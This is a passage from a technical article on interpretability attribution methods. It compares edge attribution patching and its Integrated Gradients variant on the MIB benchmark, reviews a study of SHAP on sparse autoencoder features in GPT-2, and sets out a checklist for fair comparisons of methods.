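4. At each point, compute the gradient of L with respect to the input of every component v, and average it over the m points.
5. Score the edge from u to v as (a'ᵤ − aᵤ) · (average gradient at v), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up.
6. Average over the pairs and select edges with large absolute scores.
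7. Give all the other edges their corrupted values and check whether the behaviour survives.

The blended inputs also make it possible to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those on the clean input. Plain EAP would score every edge 0 with this measure, because the divergence and its gradient are both 0 at the clean input.

Five steps is very few. In the symptom example, the same rule with five steps gives each symptom 0.2 instead of 1. But error can matter less for a ranking than for a sum, and Hanna and colleagues checked that five steps were enough for their circuits.

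The method also doesn't satisfy completeness, even with unlimited steps, because its path runs through the input embeddings while the difference in step 5 is between activations. Suppose a unit outputs a = x² and the model outputs a². Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. The gradient with respect to a is 2a, or 2x², which averages 2/3 over the path, so the unit's score is 2/3. A variant that interpolates the activations directly gives the correct score of 1, but it has to repeat the steps for each layer.

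Hanna and colleagues compared circuits found by EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks with GPT-2 small. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six when both used the task's own measure. For verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. But on a task where the model must pick the correct name from two, circuits from true activation patching recovered over 80% of the behaviour, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60%. EAP-IG's scores correlated better than EAP's with the true effects, though its errors were not consistently smaller.

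### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a shared benchmark for such methods. It uses four tasks (choosing a name, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question) and four models with up to 8 billion parameters. For a circuit C, they compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

where m is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the answer to the corrupted input. Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit behaves like the full model. One measure, the performance ratio, is the average faithfulness over circuits of many sizes. The other is the average distance of faithfulness from 1.

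The table averages results over 11 combinations of model and task. The ratios come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), who ran a competition on the benchmark.

| Method | Distance (lower is better) | Performance ratio (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.72 | |
| EAP, edges replaced by average values | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| EAP, edges replaced by corrupted values | 0.08 | 0.93 |
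| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.09 | 1.30 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs is the best method on average. It has a higher performance ratio than EAP in all 11 cases, but on distance it is better in four, worse in three and tied in four. A ratio above 1 means that the circuits do the task better than the full model, which can happen if they leave out parts that work against the correct answer. Distance is the better measure for describing the whole model, and Integrated Gradients improves it little.

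Changing the replacement values affected the distance more than adding Integrated Gradients did. The benchmark removes edges by giving them corrupted values, which favors methods that use the same values. In a small network with a known circuit, EAP-IG with blended activations did best. EAP with average values did slightly better there than EAP with corrupted values, and both did slightly better than EAP-IG with blended inputs.

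The competition entries mostly built on EAP-IG. One team averaged the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a slower method that learns which edges to remove. This raised the performance ratio for GPT-2 small on the name task from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team removed edges whose scores changed sign from one sample of the data to the next. Together with a better way of selecting edges, this gave a higher ratio than EAP-IG with blended inputs in seven of nine cases. For Llama-3.1 on one multiple-choice task, however, the distance rose from 0.14 to 0.45.

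*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses EAP-IG to look for the parts of a model that make it overstate its confidence. *Beyond Patching* (November 2026), a circuit-discovery paper, still presents EAP-IG as the remedy for gradients that vanish at the clean input.

### SHAP on sparse autoencoder features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many learned features, few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature has one meaning, but Mueller and colleagues found these features no better than neurons for locating the concepts in their benchmark.

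In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) tested attributions to such features in GPT-2 small. They used an autoencoder with 32,768 features at layer 7 and film reviews labelled positive or negative. They trained two probes, small models that predict the label from the features active at the last token. A logistic regression on all the features reached 76% accuracy, and a network with 32 hidden units on 116 commonly active features reached 74%.

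For each probe they computed SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, all relative to a sample of 100 training reviews, and added the probe's raw weights as a fourth method. They then increased each of the 116 features inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful". The table gives rank correlations with this change, first ignoring sign and then including it. Asterisks mark results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

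| Probe | Method | Size | Signed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Raw weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Network | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Network | Size of the weights | −0.01 | |

The first row covers three methods because they give the same scores for a linear model. Xie and Al-Moubayed report four significant results out of eight for this probe, but they count the same score three times. Counting each distinct score once gives two out of four. When they repeated the experiment with ten random sets of 20 features, no result remained significant after correction.

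For the linear probe, averaging a feature's signed scores over the 2,000 reviews gives its weight times the difference between the feature's average in those reviews and its average in the 100 reference reviews. Both samples come from the same data, so this difference is mostly noise and its sign is close to arbitrary, which explains the signed result. The raw weight does not have this problem, and it is the natural prediction for this test because it is how much the probe's output rises when the feature increases by one.

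A second test used scores for single reviews and set features to zero one at a time. Among features active in a review, that review's scores predicted the sign of the effect better than the averages did, with correlations of 0.14 against −0.31 for the linear probe and 0.09 against −0.44 for the network. They predicted its size no better, and clearly worse for the network (0.08 against 0.37). Single-review scores had seemed much better when the test included inactive features, but only because they identified which features were active, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing.

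In the third test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited the text. When they appended a phrase such as "it was" plus a sentiment word, SHAP separated the features that had changed from the others with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the score was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. SHAP may also give a low score to a feature tied to the deleted word because that feature is no longer active in the edited sentence.

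On the network probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another much better (0.42 to 0.80) than they predicted the effects of interventions on GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly conclude that agreement between methods does not show that they are correct. But the attributions explained the probes, not GPT-2, so SHAP could describe a probe perfectly and still fail this test if the probe uses features that GPT-2 does not use to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". The study therefore gives more reason to be cautious about using probes to find causes in a language model than to doubt SHAP itself. It also covers only one small model, one layer and one task.

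### What a fair comparison must fix and report

Sarpong and Commey trace differences between methods to five choices: the value function, the reference, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the conservation rule, which specifies what backward methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation pass from layer to layer. The right-hand column fills in their ten-item checklist of July 2026 for a surrogate like ContextCite's.

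| Item to report | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Llama-3-8B, log-odds of a fixed answer |
| 2. Features and display | Sentences, signed scores |
| 3. Reference | The question without any context |
| 4. Meaning of absence | The sentence is deleted |
| 5. Path or sampling | Each sentence kept with probability 1/2 |
| 6. Axioms | Not complete, and not linear because of Lasso |
| 7. Budget and randomness | 64 altered contexts, three seeds, spread of the scores |
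| 8. Sanity check | Scores after randomizing the model's weights |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Error on unused altered contexts, change between seeds |
| 10. Known failures | Repeated facts, pronouns |

When methods disagree, the proposed procedure is to check first that the output and features are the same, then compare the value functions and references, and then measure each method's numerical error against a run with a larger budget. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement.

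A fair comparison should hold the output, the features, the reference and the rule for removing features constant wherever the methods allow it. Methods often differ in their path or sampling scheme, so these only need to be reported. The checklist covers reporting the computing budget but does not require equal budgets, which are also needed to rank methods.

The same method name can refer to different formulas. *Wired for Overconfidence* defines EAP as an activation times its gradient, which amounts to using a reference of zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) subtracts the clean activation from the corrupted one and multiplies the difference by the gradient. If an activation is 4 on the clean input and 3 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 2, the first definition gives 8 and the second gives −2.

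The choice of output alone can decide a comparison. Suppose a paper reports that a new method beat Integrated Gradients at finding the sentence behind a model's answer, but says only that the test removed each method's top-ranked sentence and measured the effect on the answer. The model chooses between "Paris", "Lyon" and "Berlin", whose logits all start at 0. The first sentence says that the city is in France and adds 3 to the logits of Paris and Lyon. The second adds 2 to the logit of Paris alone. Removing the first sentence lowers the logit of Paris more, but removing the second lowers its probability more, so the better-scoring method depends on which output the test measured.

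| Output | Both sentences | Without the first | Without the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of Paris | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Logit of Paris minus logit of Lyon | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of Paris | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.49 |

Integrated Gradients applied to the logit of Paris gives the two sentences scores of 3 and 2, so the first ranks higher. Applied to the difference between the logits of Paris and Lyon, it gives them 0 and 2, so the second ranks higher. If a paper applied Integrated Gradients to the logit and its own method to the difference, the new method would do better on a test that measures probability and worse on one that measures the logit of Paris, even if it were Integrated Gradients under another name.

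The unit can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the first sentence has 12 words, the second has 4, and everyone uses the logit of "Paris". Summing the word scores ranks the first sentence higher, 3 to 2, but averaging them ranks the second higher, 0.5 to 0.25.
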